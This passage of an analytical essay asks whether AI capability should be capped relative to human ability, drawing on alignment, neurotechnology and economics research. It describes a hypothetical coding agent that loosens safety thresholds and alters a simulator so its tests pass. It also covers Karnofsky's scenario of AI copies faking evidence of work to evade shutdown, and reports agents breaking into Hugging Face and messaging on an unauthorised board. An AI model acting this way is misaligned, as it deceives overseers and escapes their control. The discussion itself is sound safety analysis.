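On this scale, 0 means that two goals rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), almost all reward functions lie in between, where goals are unrelated. An AI with a randomly chosen goal would therefore almost certainly be indifferent to what people want rather than opposed to it. The theorem about unmentioned goods shows why indifference can still be dangerous.

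Both measures need a written-down human goal to compare against. Researchers can supply one for a game, but Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward is rarely available outside such benchmarks. They suggest training several reward functions by different methods and placing more trust in those that agree. This would help with independent errors, but functions learned from the same biased data could all make the same mistake.

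The AI's goal is also unknown, because nobody can determine it from the weights. Developers could compare the reward model they used in training with some human standard, but the trained system may pursue something other than what that model rewarded.

### Expressed values and actions

Researchers can compare a language model's values with people's without using reward functions, by giving the model poll questions and comparing its answers with those of different populations. The result depends on how they measure closeness. Suppose 60% of a population answers "yes" to each question, and a model always answers "yes". The model agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree only 52% of the time. By this measure, the model is closer to people than they are to one another, but it represents the population poorly because it never gives the "no" answer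 that 40% of people give to each question.

The choice of population also matters. A model could match the average opinion in one country but be far from the average in another, or match a national average that doesn't reflect a deep religious divide. If its values fell inside Grace's region but always on the same side of such a divide, people on the other side might still object to it making decisions for them.

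Even a perfect match would cover only the values a model expresses. Like a fraudster, a model may give the usual answer to a question about honesty without that answer affecting what it does as an agent.

A better test would check whether a model acts on its stated values when doing so means failing a task. Researchers could ask it whether falsifying test results is wrong, then give it a programming task that it can complete only by falsifying them. OpenAI's simulated coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra are closer to this than a survey is, though a model may recognise that it is being tested. Good behaviour on familiar tasks also reveals little about choices the model has not yet faced, such as what to do when an option becomes unavailable.

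### How capability changes the harm

The same gap in values can become more dangerous as the gap in capability grows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only two of these in its objective. Whichever two they choose, total value eventually falls below its starting point, although it rises first when they choose revenue and engagement.

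The town with 12 units shows why. Suppose it starts with two units each of food, housing and leisure, and wastes the other six. A system that knows only about food and housing takes over, and value is again the sum of logarithms:

| What the system can do | Food, housing, leisure | System's own score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2, 2, 2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Use what was going to waste | 5, 5, 2 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
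| Take most of the leisure | 5.9, 5.9, 0.2 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Take nearly all of it | 5.99, 5.99, 0.02 | 3.6 | −0.3 |

The system's objective is the same in every row. At first, raising its own score also helps people, so a town that judged it by early results would conclude that its values were good enough. In the last step, its score rises by 0.03 points (before rounding) and people lose 2.3.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a more concrete case, in which an electricity company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any code change accepted. A highly competent one might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosen the thresholds that trigger them, and alter the simulator so the tests still pass. The company would then face a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

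The paper also calculates how much information about human preferences an objective must contain to be safe for a very capable system. In the simplest case, where any given outcome is achievable with probability a, the minimum is 1/a times the KL divergence between the required rate of safe outcomes and the rate among outcomes in general. If 1% of outcomes are safe, people want a safe one 99% of the time, and a is one in a billion, the minimum is about 6.5 billion bits, or 800 megabytes, which is well within reach. But if safe outcomes are so rare that identifying one takes terabytes, as the paper suggests it might, the requirement becomes impossible to meet.

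This calculation assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but the paper argues that the requirement could still be just as large. Grace's example of faces suggests that AI generalises better than this. If so, greater capability could also narrow the gap between AI and human values, because a better learner would understand more accurately what people want, although it would still have to act on that understanding.

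Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two remedies. The robot could leave every unmentioned feature as it found it, but this is difficult when nobody has a full list of those features. Or people could tell the robot to improve the things they currently care about most, let it work for a short time, and then revise its objective. In the town, they would add leisure to the objective as soon as the waste was gone.

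Revising the objective reliably improves outcomes only if the robot wastes nothing, does not interfere with the revisions, and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. If a weekly review were enough for a system that works at human speed, a system that works a thousand times faster would need one every ten minutes.

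## Could people be made more capable so that the gap stays small?

A person who could think a thousand times faster could keep up with a system that works a thousand times faster. Under OpenAI's proposal, the limits may rise as human capabilities grow. Nobody knows how to speed people up that much, but brain implants, embryo selection and working with AI might each raise human ability somewhat.

### A faster link to the brain

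A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and translates it into commands for a machine. Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, and his long-term aim is for people to become "symbiotic with AI". He has said that people have a "bandwidth problem" because communicating through their fingers is too slow (quoted in Zheng and Meister, 2024, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*).

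Altman went further in *The Merge* (2017). He thought people and machines had already begun to merge, because phones control what people do and search engines determine what they think. The merge could take the form of electrodes in the brain, or just of everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario", because he thought two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. A critic in The Nation (2026) contrasted this with Altman's statement in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools to elevate people, not entities to replace them. The two statements are compatible if the result of the merge still counts as a person.

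So far, Neuralink's implants are for people with severe paralysis. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first in January 2024, as Ashlee Vance recounts in *LIFE* magazine. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that more than 30 people had taken part in trials by 25 November 2026, when the company announced US Food and Drug Administration approval for its first pivotal trial. The trial will test whether people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, can safely use the implant to operate digital devices. The implant is still experimental, and even a successful trial would not automatically allow Neuralink to sell it, as Silverman (2026) notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

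Researchers measure the speed of brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) in bits per second. At ten bits per second, a user could make one choice among about a thousand equally likely options every second. According to company figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), able-bodied people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits per second. Several Neuralink users have reached that range, and one passed it in his first week. Methods without surgery are much slower. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, the BCI reached 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second, compared with 4.8 to 6.4 for a mouse on the same tasks.

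The best implants let people control a computer about as well as they could with a mouse, which greatly helps those who cannot move their hands but gives nobody else an advantage. Musk expects implants to beat present records "by orders of magnitude", according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*.

### Is the link the slow part?

Zheng and Meister think a better link between brains and computers would hardly speed people up, because thought is slow. They estimate that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. For example, an expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Variations in how hard the typist hits the keys don't count, because they don't change the text.

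The typist's fingers might be the slow part, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In one world-record blindfolded solution of a Rubik's cube, the player studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the player took in 65 bits at about 12 bits per second. The light-sensitive cells in one eye, by contrast, can transmit more than a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, a rate that a telephone could handle.

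Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering can get past this limit of about 10 bits per second. But that figure is a rough average. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 39 for speech and up to 50 for recognising objects. Even 50 is only five times the average, far short of a thousandfold increase in speed.

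Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that all these figures come from people using ordinary bodies, so there could be a faster stream of thought that nobody has measured. Jiang gives an evolutionary reason to doubt it. Mammals' brains differ several-thousandfold in size but have very similar rhythms, perhaps because their muscles all work at similar speeds. A brain that evolved to control a body at this pace may not form plans any faster than the body can carry them out.

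Matt Angle, whose company Paradromics makes BCIs, accepts that decisions are slow but thinks speed is the wrong test. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he imagines a fairground game in which the player throws a ball into the left hoop after seeing a picture of a cat and the right hoop after seeing a picture of a dog. Each decision carries one bit, but the fun comes from seeing the picture and making the throw, which involve far more information. He is right that many patients want to move and see for themselves, rather than tell a robot what to do. But his argument is little help to a supervisor who has to make more decisions per second, since the player still makes a one-bit decision for each picture.

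A better reply to Zheng and Meister is that bits per second measure how fast people choose, not how well. A chess player picking one of 30 legal moves conveys about five bits, whether a beginner or the world champion. An implant could therefore help people a lot by improving their choices, even if they chose no faster. But if the better choices came from a computer, healthy users might gain little they couldn't get from a screen.

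### Choosing embryos

Genetic enhancement would change the brain itself, and Altman's essay predicted that too. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much parents could raise their children's intelligence by choosing among embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A clinic would read each embryo's genes, combine the small effects of many variants into a score, and implant the embryo with the highest score. The average gain is

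gain = (expected lead of the best of n embryos, in standard deviations) × (standard deviation of predicted IQ among siblings)

Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, which gives:

| Selection | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 10, repeated for five generations | Up to 65 |

In the repeated version, laboratories would grow eggs and sperm from the chosen embryos' stem cells, combine them into new embryos and choose again, without waiting for each generation to grow up. This remains speculative in humans.

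The assumption of 7.5 points was optimistic. If a score explains a share R² of the variation in IQ, the standard deviation of predicted IQ among siblings is about 15 × √(R²/2) points. A standard deviation of 7.5 points therefore requires a score that explains half of the variation. With a score that explained 5%, the standard deviation would be 2.4 points, and choosing the best of ten embryos would add 3.6 points. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that selection with the technology of the time would add about 2.5 points on average.

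In a 2022 study of three million people, Aysu Okbay and colleagues found that the link between people's scores and how long they stayed in education shrank by about half after accounting for their parents' scores. The half that disappeared cannot help parents choose between embryos, which all have the same parents. Some companies advertise larger gains. The Guardian reported in 2024 that Heliospect Genomics was promising more than six points from choosing the best of ten embryos. By the formula above, a gain that large would require a score that explains about 14% of the variation among siblings.

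Small gains could still matter at the top of the range. If every child in a generation gained 3 points, the share with an IQ above 145 would nearly double, from about 0.13% to 0.26%. But only about one in 40 US births involves IVF. If just those children gained 3 points, the average for their generation would rise by less than a tenth of a point.

The delay is an even bigger problem. Children born in 2027 would be 25 in 2052. METR's time horizon for leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months, so it would grow almost sixfold during the pregnancy alone. Even if growth slowed to one doubling every two years, the horizon would be nearly 6,000 times longer by the time the children turned 25. Embryo selection could therefore keep the gap small only if something else held AI back for a generation.

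### Do people who work with AI become better judges?

AI assistance could reach far more people within months. It might make them better at judging an AI's work, or they might lose skills they no longer practise.

The game of Go provides some of the best evidence of improvement. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. Players began making significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also tried new moves more often, and these became more closely associated with good play, so players were probably doing more than copying the programs.

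The study compares periods rather than randomly chosen groups, so other changes in training may have contributed. Go also gives players a clear result after every game, unlike most of the work people would have to oversee. People improved but still cannot beat the best programs, so better human judgement did not close the gap even in Go.

A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues suggests that experts can lose skill quickly. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without the tool, the highly experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

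This was not a randomised comparison either. The clinics performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, compared with 795 in the first, so doctors may have been more rushed. But if the tool caused even part of the fall, that would be a problem for a relative limit, because a regulator who tested doctors only with the tool switched on would not notice that they had become worse at checking its work.

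A randomised trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues suggests that the design of an AI tool affects how much students learn when they use it. Nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. In a later exam taken without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as that group.

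The trial shows that a well-designed tool can avoid the loss of skill, but not that it makes people better at working alone. If developers want to use human ability to justify a higher limit on AI, they should test people with the tools switched off. Employers may still prefer the tool that gives answers, because it gets work done sooner.

### Who does the thinking in a merged system?

People who use AI or have a brain implant might make better decisions only because the machine is making the decisions for them. In a 2024 paper, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together improved the results when people were better than the AI, but made them worse when the AI was better. As AI improves, employers will have more reason to tell people to simply approve whatever the machine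 suggests.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Sutskever described a possible future in which everyone has an AI that earns money for them, argues for their interests in politics and sends them a short report. The person replies, "Great, keep it up," but is "no longer a participant". His solution, which he said he did not like, was for people to become part AI through "some kind of Neuralink++". The person would then understand whatever the AI understood and be fully involved in its decisions. He also thought capping the power of the most powerful superintelligence would help, though he was not sure how to do it.

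Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* likewise finds it hard to imagine people keeping their grasp on the world without a closer fusion with machines. If fusion really let people share the machines' understanding, it would answer the objection, because the minister in the earlier example, who could weigh only 20 of the 5,000 considerations behind an electricity grid, could then weigh them all.

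The slowness of human thought makes this hard. At 10 bits per second, the minister would need about 28 hours to absorb a million bits, and a fast system could revise the plan many times before then. To avoid the delay, the understanding would have to enter the brain without passing through conscious attention. Jiang doubts that brain stimulation could install a physical skill this way, because a pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's own hands and muscles. Jiang leaves open whether stimulation could add facts or ideas. If most of the understanding stayed in the machine, the minister might only feel as though they understood the plan.

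A faster BCI could also make it harder to tell whether the user or the system made a decision. Jiang notes that a word can be active in the brain when it is only one of several things a person might say, so a BCI has to let the user confirm which one they mean. A system that skipped this step would be faster, but it would sometimes act on thoughts the person was about to reject. A link that also sent signals into the brain could influence what the person wanted. Altman admitted in his essay that he found it very hard to resist what algorithms steered him to do, even though they reached him only through a screen.

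Still, the slower and simpler part of a merged mind might stay in charge. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutskever, suggested that this already happens inside the brain. Ancient drives such as the desire for status direct the much cleverer cortex, which works out what status means in a modern society. Sutskever agreed that this works remarkably reliably, but said nobody knows how evolution achieved it. The drives also don't always lead to the result they evolved for, since contraception lets people satisfy the desire for sex without having children. If the machine part of a merged mind were much cleverer than the cortex, it might find similar ways to satisfy the human part without doing what the person really wanted.

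## Is intelligence the right thing to limit?

People cannot yet raise their own abilities fast enough to keep up with AI, so the gap will stay small only if developers hold AI back. OpenAI would do this by limiting how intelligent AI becomes. But a mediocre system in charge of a chemical plant could do more harm than a brilliant one that cannot contact anyone or operate anything. Some researchers therefore want to limit something else, such as what AI systems know, what they may do or how broad their tasks are.

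### Intelligence, knowledge and control

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes the most direct case for this. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, scores a system from 0 to 1 on three things:

- Intelligence (I) is how well it picks out ideas that prove right when someone tests them, compared with others that have the same information and computing power.
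- Knowledge (K) is the relevant information it can get without running experiments or breaking into anything.
- Control (C) is the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow.

He then adds up three paths by which a system can affect the world:

competence = (I × K × C) + (K × C) + C

Suppose a system helps run a city's water supply. It could discover a new way to contaminate the water, which takes intelligence, knowledge and control. It could follow a published method, which takes only knowledge and control. Or it could open the wrong valve, which takes only control. If intelligence, knowledge and control each score 1, the total is 3. Removing the system's intelligence lowers the total to 2, removing its knowledge lowers it to 1, and removing its control lowers it to 0.

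Luuk calls the formula an accounting device rather than a calibrated law, and he chose the simplest one that fits his assumptions. It expresses his view that control matters most but cannot confirm it. His better evidence comes from history. Archimedes was perhaps as brilliant as Einstein, but he could not have discovered relativity without later mathematics and measurements of light. But rulers of ordinary ability have done enormous harm because they controlled armies and budgets. An AI system that starts with most of what people have published may already have enough knowledge to be dangerous, so the comparison with Archimedes is less reassuring in its case.

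### How much does a smarter system gain?

In Luuk's model, an agent has a list of ideas to test, and a share r of them would bring progress. An agent with intelligence b picks the best idea with probability b and otherwise picks one at random, so its chance of picking a productive idea is b + (1 − b)r. An agent with intelligence b₁ finds its next productive idea faster than one with intelligence b₂ by a factor of

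M = (b₁ + (1 − b₁)r) / (b₂ + (1 − b₂)r)

Luuk counts a score of 0.9 as superintelligent and 0.1 as ordinary. If one idea in ten is productive, the superintelligent agent picks a productive one 91% of the time and the ordinary agent 19% of the time, so M is about 4.8. If half the ideas are productive, M is only 1.7, because even random choices often work. As productive ideas become very rare, M approaches its upper limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

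Luuk also simulated agents working through 100 possible discoveries, some of which they could reach only after making others. In the harder settings, he added nine useless ideas for every real one. A test took one unit of time in digital work and 100 units in physical work. In some runs, ten key steps also needed authorisation, which made them take 20 times as long as an ordinary test in digital work and five times as long in physical work. The table gives the average time an agent needed to make all the progress it could:

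| Setting | Ordinary agent (0.1) | Superintelligent agent (0.9) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, no added useless ideas | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, slow authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, slow authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

In digital work, authorisation made the superintelligent agent 4.9 times slower but the ordinary agent only 1.6 times slower, because the ordinary agent was already spending most of its time on useless ideas. In physical work, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units, much as a superintelligent drug company would still have to wait for its clinical trials.

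The same results also support limiting intelligence. Reducing an agent's score from 0.9 to 0.1 slowed digital work by a factor of 8.6, more than authorisation did, and doing both slowed it by a factor of about 14. In physical work, the lower score slowed progress by a factor of 8.9, while authorisation slowed it by a factor of less than two. But this comparison depends on the numbers Luuk chose. By his formula, reducing the score only to 0.5 could slow an agent by a factor of 1.8 at most, and longer waits for authorisation would make authorisation look more effective.

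### Luuk's dilemma

Luuk concedes that lower intelligence delays progress in every setting, but he thinks anyone who relies on it faces a dilemma. If AI improves fast, nobody can lower a running system's intelligence before the system raises it again, so protection has to be in place beforehand. If AI improves slowly, people have time to lower its intelligence, but they also have time to restrict what it knows and controls. He adds that a system heavily stunted in Bostrom's sense would be less useful and that somebody else would build a more intelligent one.

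The dilemma is a weak objection to a ceiling that developers agree on before they train a model, which is what OpenAI proposes. If AI improves slowly, other restrictions would work, but that does not mean a limit on intelligence would fail. Luuk's point about usefulness is better, but it also applies to his own remedy, because he acknowledges that companies want to give AI broad permissions and have an incentive to drop approval steps that slow it down.

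His cap on a smarter agent's advantage is also partly built into the model. A perfect chooser scores 1, so no agent can be more than ten times as good as one that scores 0.1. If human scientists score 0.001, the cap is 1,000 times, and nobody has measured which score is closer to the truth. The model also has both agents choose from the same list, but a quality superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, might think of ideas that are on no human list.

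A more intelligent agent might also need fewer tests or find faster ones, for example by designing one experiment that settles a thousand questions. Luuk replies that the agent would first have to test the new method. He concedes that later experiments could go much faster and that his simulation leaves out this speedup.

Luuk makes a further exception for purely digital work, where a system can test ideas in seconds. With stolen passwords, it might transfer money or reconfigure a data centre before anyone reacted. He would put "physics in the loop" by requiring a physical key or approval from several people. This works only if the system cannot bypass the requirement, and some people argue that every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence would find. Luuk doubts this, but says that if it were true, restricting control would be futile and only alignment would be left. However,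 limiting intelligence would also remain an option, because a less capable system would find fewer flaws.

### Many copies of an ordinary mind

Limiting AI's intelligence would not be enough if AI systems no smarter than people could still defeat humanity. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, Cold Takes, 2022) argues that they could do so through their numbers and resources if they worked together.

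Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just trained a human-level model has enough chips to run many copies. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that one copy needs 10^14 per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could instead use it to run about 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would equal roughly 6% of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to rent more chips.

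Present clusters are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. It tentatively estimates that OpenAI was using at least a tenth of this at the end of 2025, which is about two million chips. Suppose OpenAI trained a model on 200,000 of them:

1. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and perhaps a third of that in practice.
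2. At Karnofsky's 10^14 per copy, each chip could run about 3.3 copies.
3. The training cluster could therefore run about 670,000 copies, and all of OpenAI's chips could run nearly seven million.

The copies could work all week without a break, so those on the training cluster alone would put in as many hours as 2.8 million people working 40 hours a week.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) also compares the number of tokens AI systems process in a day with the number a person reads, thinks and writes. It estimates that OpenAI could deploy the equivalent of seven million or more workers, but only for the narrow set of tasks that AI could already do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed, using 6% of its computing power. Those copies would do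 as much thinking as 50 million people, not counting their greater intelligence. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

All these numbers depend on how much compute each copy needs, as the forum post *Counting AGIs* points out. If a human-level answer took 100 times as much test-time reasoning, the training cluster in the example could run only about 6,700 copies, which is closer to the size of a large company than a country.

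Karnofsky expects the copies to prepare for attempts to switch off their servers by recruiting people to rent other servers for them, or by faking evidence that they were still doing their jobs. Keeping the number of AI systems small would not remove the danger either, because that would leave a lot of spare computing power, which one escaped copy could use to multiply. He sets aside why AI systems would cooperate against people, so his argument shows only that they would not need superhuman intelligence to succeed. Anyone convinced by it should want to limit the total computation available for running AI as well as the intelligence of each system.

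### Do more intelligent agents cause bigger losses?

*Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Overcoming Bias, 2019), by the economist Robin Hanson, argues that economic research on delegation gives no reason to fear more intelligent agents. This research studies what happens when one party, the principal, delegates work to an agent who has different aims and does things the principal cannot see. The agent may then get extra earnings, called agency rents. Hanson was replying to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had warned that AI systems might gradually take over by pursuing goals that are easy to measure.

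Hanson thinks a principal's losses to an agent probably grow in proportion to the value of the work. If one agent produces $100 and keeps $10, and a better one produces $1,000 and keeps $100, the principal's share rises from $90 to $900. In economic models, agents are usually perfectly rational, yet the losses are typically modest. Hanson also imagines a 12-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would be worse off with more capable ones.

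Edward V of England was 12 when he inherited the throne in 1483, and within three months his uncle and protector, Richard, had taken it. One case does not show that capable protectors are worse on average, but it shows that much depends on whether anyone can stop them. Stuart Armstrong makes this objection to Hanson's argument in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, pointing out that it assumes institutions or rivals will prevent AI systems from abusing their position.

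Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, searched for research that covered the disputed case and consulted several economists. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They also found that:

- most models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out a catastrophe that nobody foresaw;
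- results can change completely with small changes in a model's assumptions;
- most models assume that courts will enforce contracts;
- agency rents do not include what an agent does with its earnings, such as buying a gun and shooting the principal.

Christiano said that his scenario did not require unusually large rents, because AI systems could build up wealth through ordinary ones and later use it against people.

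Hanson replied in the comments that real principals often don't know what their agents could do, and that models which leave this out still explain a good deal. He had claimed only that people who think AI is radically different should have to show why. That is fair, but Carlier and Davidson's search shows that economists have hardly studied the case in dispute, so the lack of evidence that more intelligent agents cause bigger losses is only weak evidence that they don't.

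Hanson's claim also applies only if everything else stays equal. He lists other things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate. Some of these may come with greater AI capability. OpenAI, for example, reports that its models became harder to monitor as they improved. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) adds that similar problems of hidden information arise when AI agents delegate work to one another.

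Carlier and Davidson hoped that economists would build new models designed for AI. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) presents one. In this model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents that value both profit and a score from an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without solving the real problem. Market prices partly restrain the agents. When agents divert capacity to the unauthorised task, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Honest AI work then becomes more profitable, so agents have less reason to divert more.

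This restraint weakens if diversion makes a shared disaster more likely. An agent multiplies expected profit by 1 − q + ρq, where q is the chance of the disaster and ρ is the share of output that would survive it. If half would survive, a 10% chance of disaster makes each dollar of profit worth 95 cents, and a 40% chance makes it worth 80 cents. The score from the unauthorised task is not discounted, so diversion becomes more attractive relative to profit as disaster becomes more likely. The economy can therefore settle into a state with little diversion or one with a lot.

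Pinter's baseline model has no separate measure of intelligence. The losses depend on things like how much capacity firms delegate and what the agents value. In an extension, moving some spending from AI capacity to checking the agents' work can leave people better off. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible numbers, and their central answers implied fairly little diversion for now. This is weak evidence, since the models were in effect judging systems like themselves.

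### Narrow tasks and less autonomy

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, would limit an AI's task rather than its intelligence. He describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each doing a bounded job with bounded resources in a bounded time. A translation service could know more history, psychology and chemistry than any person and use that knowledge only to translate. It would have no long-term goals, so it would gain nothing from seeking power. Other services could develop new services, which would let AI improve very quickly without any single system rewriting itself.

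Like Chollet, Drexler distinguishes the ability to learn from skill. He points out that developers can train a system and then release a version that no longer learns, which is easier to test because it stays the same.

Luuk would keep dangerous information away from AI systems, whereas Drexler thinks a system can safely have it if its task is narrow enough. Drexler's approach would keep AI more useful, but it works only if people cannot change the task. Users of present language models can change it by typing a different request. For example, a chatbot that translates a chemistry paper can usually also answer questions about it.

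Drexler expected little demand for agents that transform themselves, because services could do the same work. So far, customers have wanted general models that can also act as agents for hours or days, and developers have supplied them. Developers would therefore probably need a rule or a strong commercial reason to build narrow services instead. Drexler also concedes that services could help people with bad intentions or help someone build a dangerous agent.

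Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting protein shapes but has little generality or autonomy. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. A general adviser that waits for a person's approval before every action lacks autonomy. Aguirre would encourage such systems, which he calls "Tool AI". He would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three, so a victim would not have to prove the developer was careless.

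Considering autonomy, generality and intelligence together explains why a calculator is harmless and a superhuman general agent may not be. Considering intelligence alone does not. But users can often add autonomy themselves, with a short program that prompts a general AI adviser for the next step, carries it out and repeats. If that is all it takes, a developer who releases the adviser has in effect released a system with all three properties. Generality and intelligence are harder for users to add, so regulators would have more reason to limit those in the model itself.

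### What a limit on intelligence still adds

Restrictions on knowledge and control work less well against a more intelligent system. Suppose a bank has three independent safeguards against fraudulent payments, and each stops 99% of attempts by a system of human ability. Only one attempt in a million gets past all three. A more capable system that beats each safeguard half the time would succeed in one attempt in eight. Luuk's simulation leaves this out, because its agents can postpone the authorisation steps but cannot trick their way through them.

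AI agents have already got round restrictions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Pinter mentions the attack as an example of AI agents harming another firm. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a board nobody had authorised. The attack supports Luuk's call for stronger controls, since better isolation might have prevented it, but it also shows that developers cannot assume their controls will hold.

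A limit on intelligence could also help with dangers nobody has foreseen. To restrict knowledge or control, someone has to decide in advance which facts and actions are dangerous. A water company can lock the valve that releases chlorine, but it cannot design a safeguard against a method of attack that no engineer has imagined. A less intelligent system would be less likely to think of one.

A limit on intelligence would add the least safety where people can put a physical barrier between a system and the harm it might do. If a dam's gates open only when two engineers turn their keys, the engineers' judgement matters more than the system's intelligence, at least until the system is clever enough to persuade them both. The limit would add the most safety for general agents working online, where they can test ideas quickly and only software restricts them.

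## Could a limit be enforced?

A limit on general agents protects people only if somebody can tell when a system has exceeded it and can make the developer stop. This requires predicting what each system will do, including after training, and restraining many companies and governments around the world, each of which might gain by going further than the rest.

### Can anyone prove that a system is safe?

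Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, proved that no general procedure can decide whether any given program will harm people. They started from the halting problem, which asks whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing had shown in the 1930s that no procedure answers this correctly for every program. Their proof has four steps:

1. Suppose a checker could take any program and its input and always determine correctly whether running it would harm people.
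2. Take any program T that cannot affect the outside world. Write a new program that runs T and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people only if T stops, so the checker's verdict also reveals whether T stops.
4. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

For example, T might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether such a number exists. The checker would have to find out whether one does to decide whether the new program was dangerous.

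*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that defeats a checker more directly. The program runs its own copy of the checker on itself, then does the opposite of what the checker predicted.

To apply the theorem to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program. They conclude that nobody could contain it without accepting some chance of error, however small. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied that engineers need only check particular programs, not every possible one. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

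Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argue that formal proofs work only for narrow classes of program, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in this way. CSER answers that designers could build a very capable machine that does not run arbitrary programs. CSER is right that the theorem does not rule this out, but giving up that ability would be a real loss today, because people use AI agents largely to write and run new code.

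The proof also does not depend on how intelligent the system is. It applies equally to an ordinary laptop with enough memory, so keeping AI near human ability would not avoid the problem. Alfonseca and colleagues note that a related theorem implies no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is superintelligent. Regulators therefore cannot have a universal test for a relative limit, though they can still test particular systems.

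### Systems designed to be checked

Melo and colleagues want developers to build systems from parts whose properties they have already proved. A typical neural network always finishes its calculation, so in principle a tester could try every possible input, but a prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^5,000 forms, which is too many to test. Filtering the output is much easier. If a network controls an insulin pump, a simple program can replace any dose above the safe maximum with no dose, and engineers can prove that no single dose will exceed the maximum.

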